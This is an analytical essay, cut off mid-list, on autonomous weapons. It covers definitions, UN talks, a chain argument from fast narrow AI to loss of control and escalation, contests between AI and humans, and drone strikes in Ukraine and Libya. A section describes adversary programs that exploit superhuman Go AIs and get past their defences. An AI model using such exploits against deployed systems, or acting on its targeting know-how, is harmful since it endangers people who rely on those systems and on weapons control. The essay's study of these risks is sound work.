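# Narrow superhuman military AI and loss of control in autonomous engagement

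## Autonomous weapons and the steps of an attack

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Examples include naval mines, which predate the computer, guns that shoot down missiles, and drones that search for radar stations. Each does only one military job or a few closely related ones. Diplomats have discussed rules for these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, mostly out of concern for civilians and the laws of war. Another concern is that some of these weapons act so fast that a person may not manage to stop a mistaken attack. Such an attack on another country's forces could start a war that no government chose, or widen one already under way.

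### The five steps

Soldiers call one attack on one target an engagement. It runs from the moment a sensor picks up the target to the moment of impact, and it breaks down fairly naturally into detecting, identifying, deciding and firing, with an assessment afterwards. (The US armed forces teach a longer list: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. It covers the same ground.)

Detecting a target means distinguishing it from its background, for example by separating its radar echo from the echoes from waves. Machines took over much of this work during the Second World War, and nobody seriously proposes returning it to human lookouts in air and naval warfare.

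Identifying means working out what the detected object is and whose it is. Machines have helped with this for just as long, but with more mixed results. A friendly aircraft can answer a coded radio query automatically, and software can sort radar tracks by speed, height and course. But an aircraft that doesn't reply isn't necessarily hostile, because civilian aircraft carry no military transponder and a damaged friendly one may not answer.

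Then a person or a machine decides whether to attack, when, and with which weapon. This step is hard because the laws of war require an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the expected military gain, and no sensor measures either.

Firing includes aiming, launch and guidance. Torpedoes that steered themselves towards the noise of a ship's propellers entered service in 1943, and homing missiles have worked on similar principles ever since. With most of these weapons, a person picks the target and the weapon only has to reach it. Assessment comes after impact and involves judging whether the attack worked and whether another is needed.

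Machines have performed most of the individual steps of an attack for decades. An autonomous weapon differs because it goes from identifying a target to firing without waiting for anybody.

The Phalanx, a radar-directed 20-millimetre gun that the US Navy has carried since about 1980, is the standard example. It is a ship's last defence against incoming missiles. In automatic mode, its search radar detects nearby objects, and a computer compares each object's speed and course with preset thresholds to pick out threats to the ship. The gun then opens fire. Its radar tracks both the missile and the bullets, and the computer corrects the aim until the two meet. If the missile breaks up, the gun turns to the next threat. The system carries out all five steps without human action because a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last 1,500 metres in five seconds. By 2015 at least thirty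 countries had defensive weapons with a similar mode, on ships, vehicles or bases.

The Israeli-made Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. A crew launches it towards a region where they expect enemy air-defence radars. The Harpy compares the radar signals it receives with a stored library and, when one matches, dives into the transmitter. At launch the crew does not know which radar it will hit, or whether it will hit one at all. The Harpy cannot assess the result because it is destroyed in the attack.

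In a pressure mine, detection, identification and decision happen in a single mechanical event, when enough weight closes a switch. Some naval mines are more selective and respond only to a particular combination of noise, magnetism and water pressure.

All three weapons depend on a target profile, the pattern of sensor data that the weapon treats as a target. For the Phalanx the profile is something small, fast and closing on the ship. For the Harpy it is a type of radar signal, and for the mine it is a weight. The person who activates the weapon chooses a kind of object, an area and a period, but which particular object is struck, and exactly where and when, depends on chance. Much of the legal worry comes from this. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the Geneva organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental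 Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians before the strike. The bus is no longer a lawful target, but it may well look exactly the same to a sensor.

Warships and missiles do not change status like that, which partly explains why armed forces have so far been comfortable using autonomous weapons against them. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that militaries already use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians and often under human supervision, but warns that these constraints are loosening. There are disputed reports that Ukrainian and Russian forces have both used autonomous drones to kill people.

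### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually sort weapons by the place of the person in "the loop", the cycle that runs from detection to assessment.

A person is in the loop when the weapon cannot attack until that person approves the particular attack. The US Army has tested a machine gun on a remote-controlled mount that works this way. Software detects possible targets and the user selects among them, according to a photo caption in WBUR's *Autonomous weapons would take warfare to a new domain without humans*. The army named it the Autonomous Remote Engagement System, which is misleading because a gun that needs a soldier to choose the target is not an autonomous weapon in the sense above.

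A person is on the loop when the weapon will attack unless that person stops it. For example, a Phalanx in automatic mode fires unless the sailor watching its display halts it. A person is out of the loop when he or she can neither approve the attack nor stop it, as with the original Harpy after launch. Both kinds of weapon count as autonomous.

These labels describe how a weapon is used more than the hardware itself. The crew of a Phalanx can also set it to wait for human approval, which puts a person in the loop. The labels also don't indicate how well a person can supervise the weapon. A sailor with five seconds and a blurry track is "on the loop" just as much as one with five minutes and a clear picture.

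None of this takes much intelligence. A pressure mine is autonomous but contains no artificial intelligence (AI). Where newer weapons do use AI, it is narrow AI, meaning a system that performs one task or a small family of tasks and cannot take on others. Chess programs, for example, can beat every human player but cannot do unrelated tasks. General intelligence is the ability to understand, plan and learn across most of the tasks people do, whereas autonomy is how much a machine does without a person. A language model that drafts plans for a staff officer does not attack anything, though its abilities are far broader than those of a Harpy, which can only pick a target and destroy it. Public discussion of "killer robots" tends to confuse autonomy with general intelligence, which gives the impression that an autonomous weapon must be intelligent.

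### Two definitions and no treaty

The US Department of Defense's internal rule on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "select and engage targets" after activation with no more input from its operator. Supervised weapons count too, even if the operator can override them. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons as those with autonomy in their "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets.

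As written, these definitions are very similar. Both are based on selecting and attacking targets, and neither mentions AI or learning. Both cover the Phalanx in automatic mode as well as the Harpy.

The definitions differ only in borderline cases, because each body wanted a definition for a different purpose. The department was writing for its own engineers and commanders, who need to know which projects require special review. It therefore has a separate "semi-autonomous" class for weapons that attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This class includes most homing missiles. The department also exempts mines from the directive, although they fit its definition. The ICRC wants a treaty and starts from the people a weapon might hit. Its August 2026 proposals would outlaw any weapon whose target profile represents a person, a distinction the department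 had no reason to make in its definition.

In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the philosophers Björn Lundgren and Nathan Wood call this shared conception the "standard view" and argue that it is too broad for most purposes. It covers landmines, missile interceptors and radar-seeking missiles that have existed for decades. Read loosely, it even covers a chatbot that picks out foreign social-media users and posts propaganda at them. Lundgren and Wood also note that a definition based on what a weapon *can* do, read strictly, excludes a weapon that has malfunctioned, so they add the words "if properly functioning". This flaw is smaller, but it matters more than they suggest to anyone interested in accidents.

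The alternative is to require more of a machine before calling it autonomous. British military doctrine in 2017 reserved the word for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and also said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Hardly anyone could have had weapons that met this definition, and Lundgren and Wood suspect that this was its purpose. They make a related complaint about the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, whose 2022 definition begins with an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood argue that if autonomy implies that a weapon rewrites itself in the field, nobody could test it properly and its use would be illegal from the start, so the definition would settle the debate in advance. This is a good objection to making learning part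 of the definition, but it is probably less fair to Taddeo and Blanchard. Almost any computer can change its internal states, and they list the ability to change its own rules as something such a weapon *may* have.

States have come closer to a common wording for lethal autonomous weapon systems than is often reported. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts particular arms, and its members decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report that includes a "characterization" of these systems. Lundgren and Wood quote its core, which is a capability to identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without intervention by the human operator. The ICRC had called the draft version a "workable and principled definition".

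But it is not an agreed legal definition, and the states took care to keep it from becoming one by accident. Hours before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the paragraph "a working characterization", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), expressly left room to modify the wording later and to exclude "certain types of systems". Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that the characterization is descriptive, and added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis on the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", which describes the outcome fairly well.

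Part of the difficulty is technical. Some governments want to separate "autonomous" weapons from "highly automated" ones, but ICRC (2016) noted that many experts see no clear line between the two. The word "lethal" is also disputed. Critics in the 2025 talks objected that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon itself (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). The 2026 compromise kept the word and tied it to capability. Lundgren and Wood reply that this excludes very little, since debris from a missile interceptor can also kill someone.

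The group also rejected proposals to define the weapons by their purpose or primary function. Such a definition would have let a state escape the label by declaring that its weapon was designed for some harmless job. Another question was how precisely a person must choose the target, and In den Bosch recorded an understanding that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the attackers have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class, such as any tank in the valley, and the weapon selects which tanks to attack, it still falls within the characterization.

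The larger obstacle is that every choice of words affects whose weapons a future treaty would restrict, and states disagree about whether there should be a treaty. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript records a preparatory meeting in September at which Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes to the text at the last minute. Because decisions require consensus, the reluctant states win most of these arguments. In November 2026 the full conference gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites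 a campaigners' count of 98 states that supported a binding text or were open to negotiating one.

### From a fast weapon to an unwanted war

Diplomats have focused mostly on the laws of war, but escalation has been a recognized concern for years. ICRC (2021) named "dangers of conflict escalation" among the risks of autonomous weapons, alongside harm to civilians and combatants. The concern is easier to examine as a chain of five premises. Premises 1 to 3 lead to loss of control, meaning that the people responsible for a weapon can no longer direct or stop it in time to prevent harm they do not want. Premises 4 and 5 lead from a local accident to a larger war. The argument applies even if the weapons have no general intelligence or wishes of their own.

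1. Machines outperform people at parts of an engagement, for instance at detecting a small, fast target or at aiming a gun.
2. This advantage leads armed forces to let machines choose targets and attack them, since a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not.
3. People then cannot correct a weapon's errors in time.
4. Errors provoke reactions from the other side, and some of those reactions are automated as well.
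5. Leaders widen the war, or strike first, out of fear of what the other side will do next.

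## What it means to be superhuman at one military task

The first premise in the chain is that machines outperform people at parts of an engagement. This is trivially true of some tasks, such as long division, so the premise has to specify which military tasks it covers. A system is superhuman at a task if it is reliably better than the best people at that task, under stated conditions. A claim that a weapon is superhuman therefore has to specify a measure (such as the share of incoming missiles it hits), the people it is compared with, and the test conditions. The claim may be false if any of these change. For example, a drone that beats champions around a course of gates it already has on a map may be very bad at finding a truck in a wood.

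### Speed, control, search, endurance and judgement

Reaction time is the easiest advantage to measure. In 1885 the psychologist Julius Merkel timed people who had to press a different key for each of up to ten signals. They took about 190 milliseconds when only one signal was possible, about 320 with two, and more than 600 with ten. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick proposed that such times follow t = b log₂(n + 1), where n is the number of equally likely signals and b is a constant between about 0.15 and 0.2 seconds. Doubling the number of possible signals therefore adds a roughly fixed delay.

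Those signals were all clear, and people respond more slowly when the evidence is doubtful. People asked which way a cloud of mostly random dots is drifting typically answer within half a second if the drift is obvious. If it is faint, they take nearly twice as long and are often wrong. Surprise also slows people down. In Marc Green's 2000 review of braking studies, drivers took about 0.7 seconds to respond, including moving the foot, when they expected to brake, and about 1.5 seconds when something unexpectedly entered the road. Working out whether a radar track is an airliner takes far longer than any of these responses.

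Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich, who built the racing drone Swift, reported an average delay between seeing and steering of 220 milliseconds for expert drone pilots and 40 milliseconds for Swift. A newer drone from Delft University of Technology, described in *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), is faster at some steps, taking 90 pictures a second and updating its motor commands 500 times a second. At its top speed of 28 metres a second, it travels about 30 centimetres between pictures, but about six metres in the time a pilot needs to react. Good pilots partly make up for this by learning the course and steering ahead of time, so the delay hurts them most when something unexpected happens.

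Precise control is a separate advantage. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) describes time trials in Zurich in June 2022 in which an autonomous drone beat three champion pilots, flying a shorter path and passing closer to the edges of the gates. But cameras around the hall tracked the drone and gave it almost perfect position data, which a drone in combat is unlikely to have.

Machines can also examine more possible actions before choosing one. This ability makes game programs so strong, and it would help a warship allocate a few interceptors among many incoming missiles. Another advantage is endurance, because software's performance does not decline from boredom as a person's does. Norman Mackworth studied this problem for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s by having people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first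 half-hour.

Judgement means deciding whether an attack is lawful, worthwhile or wise. There is no agreed way to score it, so nobody can currently show that a machine is superhuman at it. None of the contests below was designed to test it.

### Dogfights

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held its AlphaDogfight trials in August 2020. Eight teams entered programs that flew a simulated F-16 fighter in close-range, one-on-one combat. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's entry, which learned by trial and error over tens of thousands of simulated fights and finished second. The program adjusted the controls 50 times per simulated second. An aircraft damaged its opponent by pointing its nose at it, without firing bullets. The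 opponent lost "health" whenever it was between 500 and 3,000 feet in front of the nose and inside a narrow cone, and it lost health faster at shorter range. An aircraft that ran out of health or dropped below 1,000 feet lost the fight.

Lockheed's program beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course by five rounds to none. The overall winner, built by the small company Heron Systems, also beat its human opponent 5–0.

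These results are impressive, but the simulation favoured the programs. They continuously received the opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health, without sensor noise, while a real pilot has to keep the other aircraft in sight and estimate most of this. The enemy was also alone and already identified, so the simulation tested only two steps of an engagement, manoeuvring and aiming. The programs also took head-on shots, which air force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision, so the pilots had probably had little practice against them.

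Five rounds is a small sample, too. If rounds are independent, a 5–0 result rules out only a true win rate below about 55 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level. Lockheed's own tests are better evidence of reliability. The team ran 100 simulated fights between its final program and a simpler controller, one of the three components the program was built from. Starting positions varied, and each side got both good and bad ones. The final program, which had beaten an expert pilot in all five rounds, won 62 of these fights and lost 26.

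DARPA and the air force then moved to a real aircraft, and between December 2022 and September 2023 AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 flights. In September 2023 it flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at a closing speed of 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and, according to DARPA, never had to take over during a dogfight. Officials would not say who won. The flights were mainly meant to show that learned software can fly a fighter aggressively within safety rules. They are good evidence that it can, but they aren't evidence of superhuman skill.

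By 2026 the Air Force had moved on to buying drone wingmen. *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026) reports that six other companies will compete to supply the autonomy software. The purchase shows confidence in the technology, but no scored contest between software and human pilots in real fighters seems to have been made public.

### Drone racing

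Drone racing provides better data, because there are more contests and races are timed. Human pilots wear goggles showing the view from the drone's camera and steer it through small gates at 60 to 100 miles an hour.

Swift raced three champions in 2022, relying on its own camera and motion sensors. Kaufmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. It lost four races by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate and only two by being slower. The team had used external tracking cameras to measure Swift's errors on the same track and trained it to compensate. At its best, Swift was clearly faster than the champions, but it won only 60 per cent of its races, which is a rather weak form of "reliably better".

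The help from tracking cameras seems to have mattered. In *On Your Own* (2025), researchers in Abu Dhabi raced a drone without external tracking against a human, and the human was faster, at 5.04 seconds to the drone's 5.60.

In April 2025 the organisers of a competition in Abu Dhabi banned such tracking altogether. They supplied drones with a single forward camera and set a course of two laps through eleven square gates. Bahnam and colleagues' MonoRace drone then beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. ESA (2025), the European Space Agency, whose researchers had worked on an early version of the control method, called it the first such win in an international competition. (The full study reached *Science Robotics* only in October 2026. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, dates the race to November 2025, but that can't be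 right, since ESA reported the victory in July.)

MonoRace finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59. Its semi-final and final opponents were much slower in their other heats, with best times of 19.71 and 20.74 seconds. None of its three opponents completed the course against it. MonoRace won the final, though neither drone has a finishing time for that race. The network that steers it is tiny, with three layers of 64 artificial neurons, so flying faster than a world champion takes very little general intelligence.

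MonoRace had a map of the gates, which were all the same known shape. Bahnam and colleagues point out that people adapt to differently shaped gates without training, whereas their vision software depends on the gates being rectangular. MonoRace also could not detect other drones. In a separate race with four AI drones in the air, it flew into one it was overtaking.

The team trained several versions and found that the faster ones tended to crash more. The version that won the solo time trial completed five of seven flights, and both crashes happened when hard manoeuvres overloaded a motion sensor. The most dependable version was about six seconds slower and completed 88.4 per cent of 43 flights. Most of its failures were due to hardware or work still in progress. At that rate, the chance of ten successful flights in a row is about 29 per cent.

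At the next championship, in January 2026, the South Korean champion Minchan Kim beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute in a best-of-nine final. The Malaysian news agency Bernama reported that the drone's team had set the fastest autonomous lap of the event, 12.032 seconds. According to DroneDJ (2026), the score was four wins each when the drone clipped a gate and failed to recover. Kim knew the course by heart, according to Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, so in a sense he had a map too. One match decided by one mistake can't establish that people are better, but together with the 2025 result it suggests that the best drones are now about level with champions at winning races and ahead of them in raw speed.

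### Shooting down drones

Interception is closer to war than racing is, and some of the evidence comes from combat. Ukraine uses small interceptor drones against the Shahed, a cheap propeller-driven attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Varenikova, 2026) gives an eyewitness account of the manufacturer SkyFall testing an interceptor against a replica Shahed. The software, trained on more than 10,000 videos of interceptions, detected the target long before the pilot could have. The pilot flew towards the target until its shape was clear, told the software to follow it, let go of the controls, and then pressed a button to order the strike.

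This is decent evidence of superhuman detection, at least for one kind of target the system knew well, in a test its maker arranged. It isn't yet evidence of superhuman interception. SkyFall reports dozens of AI-assisted hits since November 2025, among thousands of interceptions overall, but doesn't give the number of attempts, so nobody can compare the AI-assisted hit rate with that of human pilots. Ukraine's defence minister has said that another company, MaXon, automated 95 per cent of the interception process. That figure measures how much of the work the machine does, not how well it does it. A person still selects the target and authorises the attack.

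Varenikova also reports that telling friendly forces from enemy ones remains a major challenge. A Shahed over Kyiv is about as easy to identify as any target in war, because it has a distinctive shape and is almost certainly hostile.

### Superhuman programs that lose at Go

All these systems are quite new, and more training might eliminate their failures. The board game Go is a harder test of whether it would, because the best Go programs have been far stronger than any human for years. The rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and the program trains against an opponent that is trying to win, so if skill alone made a system reliable, it should do so in Go.

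Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could obtain the KataGo neural network's evaluation of any position but had no access to the network's internal workings. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

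The adversary wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which already makes it much stronger than the best humans. At ten million positions per move, a search that takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

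Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it easily. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, studied its games and learned its strategy. The team's page *Human games* records that he won 14 of 15 games without computer help against the top-ranked program on a popular Go server.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each improved program.

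- Training on hand-made examples stopped the original attack. But a new adversary using a different ring won 56 per cent of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another, against a slightly older version searching 512 positions, won 91 per cent with an unrelated trick.
- Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender produced a program that rarely lost to the attacks it had seen. A fresh adversary then beat it in 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move, using less than 5 per cent of the defender's training computation. Against a deeper search of 4,096 positions, the same adversary won only 4 per cent.
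- Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer, left the weakness in place. The new program lost 78 per cent of games to an adversary trained against it.

The defences increased the resources needed for an attack, and any one known attack could be stopped with fairly little effort. But the defences didn't work well against variations that a human would handle easily.

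Tseng and colleagues' experiments still seem to be the latest direct test in Go, but 2026 studies of other games support the same conclusion. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), card-game programs that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points against an opponent trained to exploit them, although the test used only one training run per program. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trained exploiter beat every program tested in a two-player fighting game, and that people could beat the programs fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks. Neither study showed that its programs were superhuman, so both are weaker evidence than the Go results.

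### Average skill and worst-case reliability

A system's average skill is its mean probability of winning against the opponents it usually meets. Its worst-case reliability is its lowest probability of winning against any opponent it could meet. KataGo's average is close to 1 against human players who don't know the trick, but its worst case is at most 0.027 when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Ratings and championships roughly measure the average and provide almost no information about the worst case.

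In war, a system's performance tends towards its worst case, because the enemy chooses tactics to find its weaknesses. Weapons may be harder to exploit than KataGo, since armed forces keep their software secret and an enemy can't play millions of practice games against it. Wang and colleagues also allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But Pelrine's wins show that a person can use a known attack against a program he has never examined, and armies capture each other's drones.

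People can also perform very badly. All three champions failed to finish against MonoRace, and trained crews have shot down airliners. A fair comparison would therefore compare the worst human performance with the worst machine performance on the same task, whereas the contests above mostly compared people and machines at their best.

The distinction matters even without a clever enemy, because o can also stand for a situation, such as strange weather or an aircraft the designers never thought of. Suppose a system identifies radar tracks correctly 999 times in 1,000, far better than any human crew. It would make about ten mistakes over 10,000 tracks. If one of them involves an armed patrol from a neighbouring country, the high average accuracy does not make that mistake less serious.

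Rare situations are also the hardest to train for. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) gives the example of software that detects nuclear missile launches. Developers have no large collection of real nuclear attacks to train it on, so they would have to use simulated ones, which raises the risk of hidden flaws. Horowitz adds that people tend to overrate new technology and then check its output less carefully. A long run of good results on ordinary days would encourage both tendencies, but would be very little evidence of how the software would behave in a crisis.

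## Weapons that search for and attack targets on their own

The second premise in the chain is that armed forces let machines choose and attack targets because the machines have an advantage over people. The best current evidence, from Ukraine, only partly supports this. Both armies there are moving towards weapons that pick their own targets, but largely because radio jamming cuts pilots off from their drones. A machine doesn't have to be very good to do better than a pilot who has lost the video feed.

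### Choosing a target and choosing an area

Many of the attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which carry explosives and which a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera. Many now have "last-mile" guidance. The pilot selects an object on the screen, such as a bunker or a vehicle, while the video link still works, according to Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. Software then tracks the object and steers towards it even if the link fails. Many cameras have used similar tracking for years to focus on moving subjects. Russia introduced machine vision on its Lancet-3 loitering munition in the second half of 2023, according to Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, and Ukraine demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024.

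With last-mile guidance, a person looks at a particular object shortly before impact and decides to attack it. The drone may lose the object or drift onto something next to it, but it does not search for another target. It is essentially a cheap homing missile, so it is not an autonomous weapon.

When a drone searches for targets on its own, its crew instead sets an area and a target profile. For a camera drone, the profile is a list of object types, such as "tank" or "truck", that a neural network has learned to recognise from labelled pictures. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes roughly how an attack would go. The drone navigates by comparing the ground below with stored images of the terrain. Its software looks for shapes that resemble the listed types and scores each match. When a score passes a preset threshold, the drone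 locks on and dives.

The crew has then delegated the choice of object, the moment of attack and the check that the object really is what it looks like. It still chooses the area, which matters more than one might expect. Suppose the area contains T real targets and C harmless objects that look somewhat similar. The software flags a real target with probability d and a harmless object with probability f. If drones attack everything flagged, the expected numbers imply that the share of attacks on harmless objects is about

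fC / (dT + fC).

The values used here, d = 0.8 and f = 0.02, are invented, but they assume the software performs fairly well. On a stretch of front with ten military vehicles and five civilian ones, about 1 per cent of attacks would target civilian vehicles. On a road with two military vehicles and 200 civilian ones, the same software would target civilian vehicles in about 71 per cent of attacks.

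Developers rarely publish anything like f. The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company that works with Ukraine, told Euromaidan Press that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty. But the percentages he showed were the software's confidence scores for pictures of vehicles, and those scores don't measure how often it is wrong.

Outside observers can also find it hard to tell the two kinds of drone apart. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade have described the Bumblebee, a drone from a company owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), its software helps pick out a specific target from a database and guides the drone to it, with or without a pilot. Whether that makes it an autonomous weapon depends on whether somebody confirms the target, which may vary from one flight to the next.

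### Jamming and the hunt for pilots

A radio-controlled first-person-view (FPV) drone sends video to its pilot over one link and receives commands over another. A jammer disrupts both by transmitting noise. Jamming works best near the target, where the drone is close to the jammer and far from the pilot, and where hills or trees may block the signal as the drone descends. The pilot therefore tends to lose the video during the final approach, when accurate steering matters most.

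Last-mile guidance is mainly meant to solve this problem, and it seems to work. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An army then needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are rough, and the study is based on interviews with officials and with manufacturers, who have a reason to exaggerate. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. Still, some of these modules cost only about $70, so even a much smaller improvement would pay for them.

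But last-mile guidance helps only if the pilot can get the drone close enough to choose a target. CSIS puts the usual recognition range in combat at about one kilometre. If jamming covers the whole approach, an army can connect the drone to its pilot with a long fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect but which adds weight and can snag. It can instead let the drone search for a target on its own.

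Longer flights raise the same choice. Jamming also disrupts satellite navigation, so the drone has to find its way by camera, as Tomahawk cruise missiles did in the 1980s, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*. In autumn 2025, the Kyiv Independent saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let its deep-strike drones select targets, because they spend so long flying over Russian cities. By June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry was describing drones that an operator flies to a target grid, where onboard systems take over "navigation and targeting", according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). "Targeting" might only mean homing in on something that planners have already picked, but if it means choosing the target, Ukraine's position changed in less than a year.

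Russia's Rubicon centre, an elite drone organisation, has made killing Ukrainian drone operators a priority. A drone that needs no link to its operator can take off from further back, and its crew can leave before it reaches its target. Ukraine is also short of soldiers, and one person could launch many such drones.

None of these reasons requires the machine to be better than a human pilot, and it apparently isn't better at finding targets. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots spotted. Snow or a new coat of paint on a parked bomber can confuse the software. The second premise is easier to satisfy than it first appears, because armies may delegate to a mediocre machine whenever the alternative is no attack. The weapons they delegate to may therefore be less capable than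 the word "superhuman" suggests.

### The test near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* about a test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. They then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which the software searched a set area and attacked what it found. The crew had no connection to the drones and received no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Operators who later flew piloted drones over the area concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

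The account relies on the word of a manufacturer with products to sell. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Nobody watched the attacks, so the deaths are inferred from what was found on the ground afterwards, in an area where both armies were constantly firing at each other.

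Kokhanovskyy may well be telling the truth. A single demonstration isn't especially hard to engineer, and admitting to such a test brings bad publicity as well as good. But his account doesn't establish how many of the ten drones hit anything, or whether any hit something a pilot would have spared. Small Wars Journal argues that this problem is likely to be general, because a weapon without a data link may leave no video or operator's log.

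Taken at face value, the result is also modest, since ten drones found perhaps three targets. Ukraine had other reasons not to go further, including its ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, so one academic who spoke to *New Scientist* went a bit far in concluding that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop. The ban may not last in its current form, as officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

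If "everything it sees" is accurate, the target profile protected nobody, and civilians and Ukrainian soldiers were safe only if they were outside the area.

### Libya in 2020

An older claim comes from a United Nations panel of experts, which reported in March 2021 on fighting in the Libyan civil war a year earlier. Forces loyal to the government in Tripoli had pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems", including the Turkish Kargu-2 quadcopter, had hunted down the convoys. It added that the autonomous systems could attack without a data link to an operator.

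The panel did not report a killing by an autonomous drone, although newspapers described this as the first. Its report doesn't identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2, and it describes what the weapon's programming allowed without showing that a particular attack took place in that mode. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator has to approve each attack. The evidence is thinner than for Chasiv Yar, where the supplier says that such an attack took place.

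### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is from Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, exploded near a petrol station there, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The *New York Times* published the findings of Ukrainian investigators in August.

Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises their evidence:

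- The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals.
- Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules inside the drones. These are small computers for robots and cameras that cost a few hundred dollars.
- The module's memory was not encrypted. It held pictures of the terrain, for navigation, and code showing which kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack. Propane tanks were among them, dev.ua reports.

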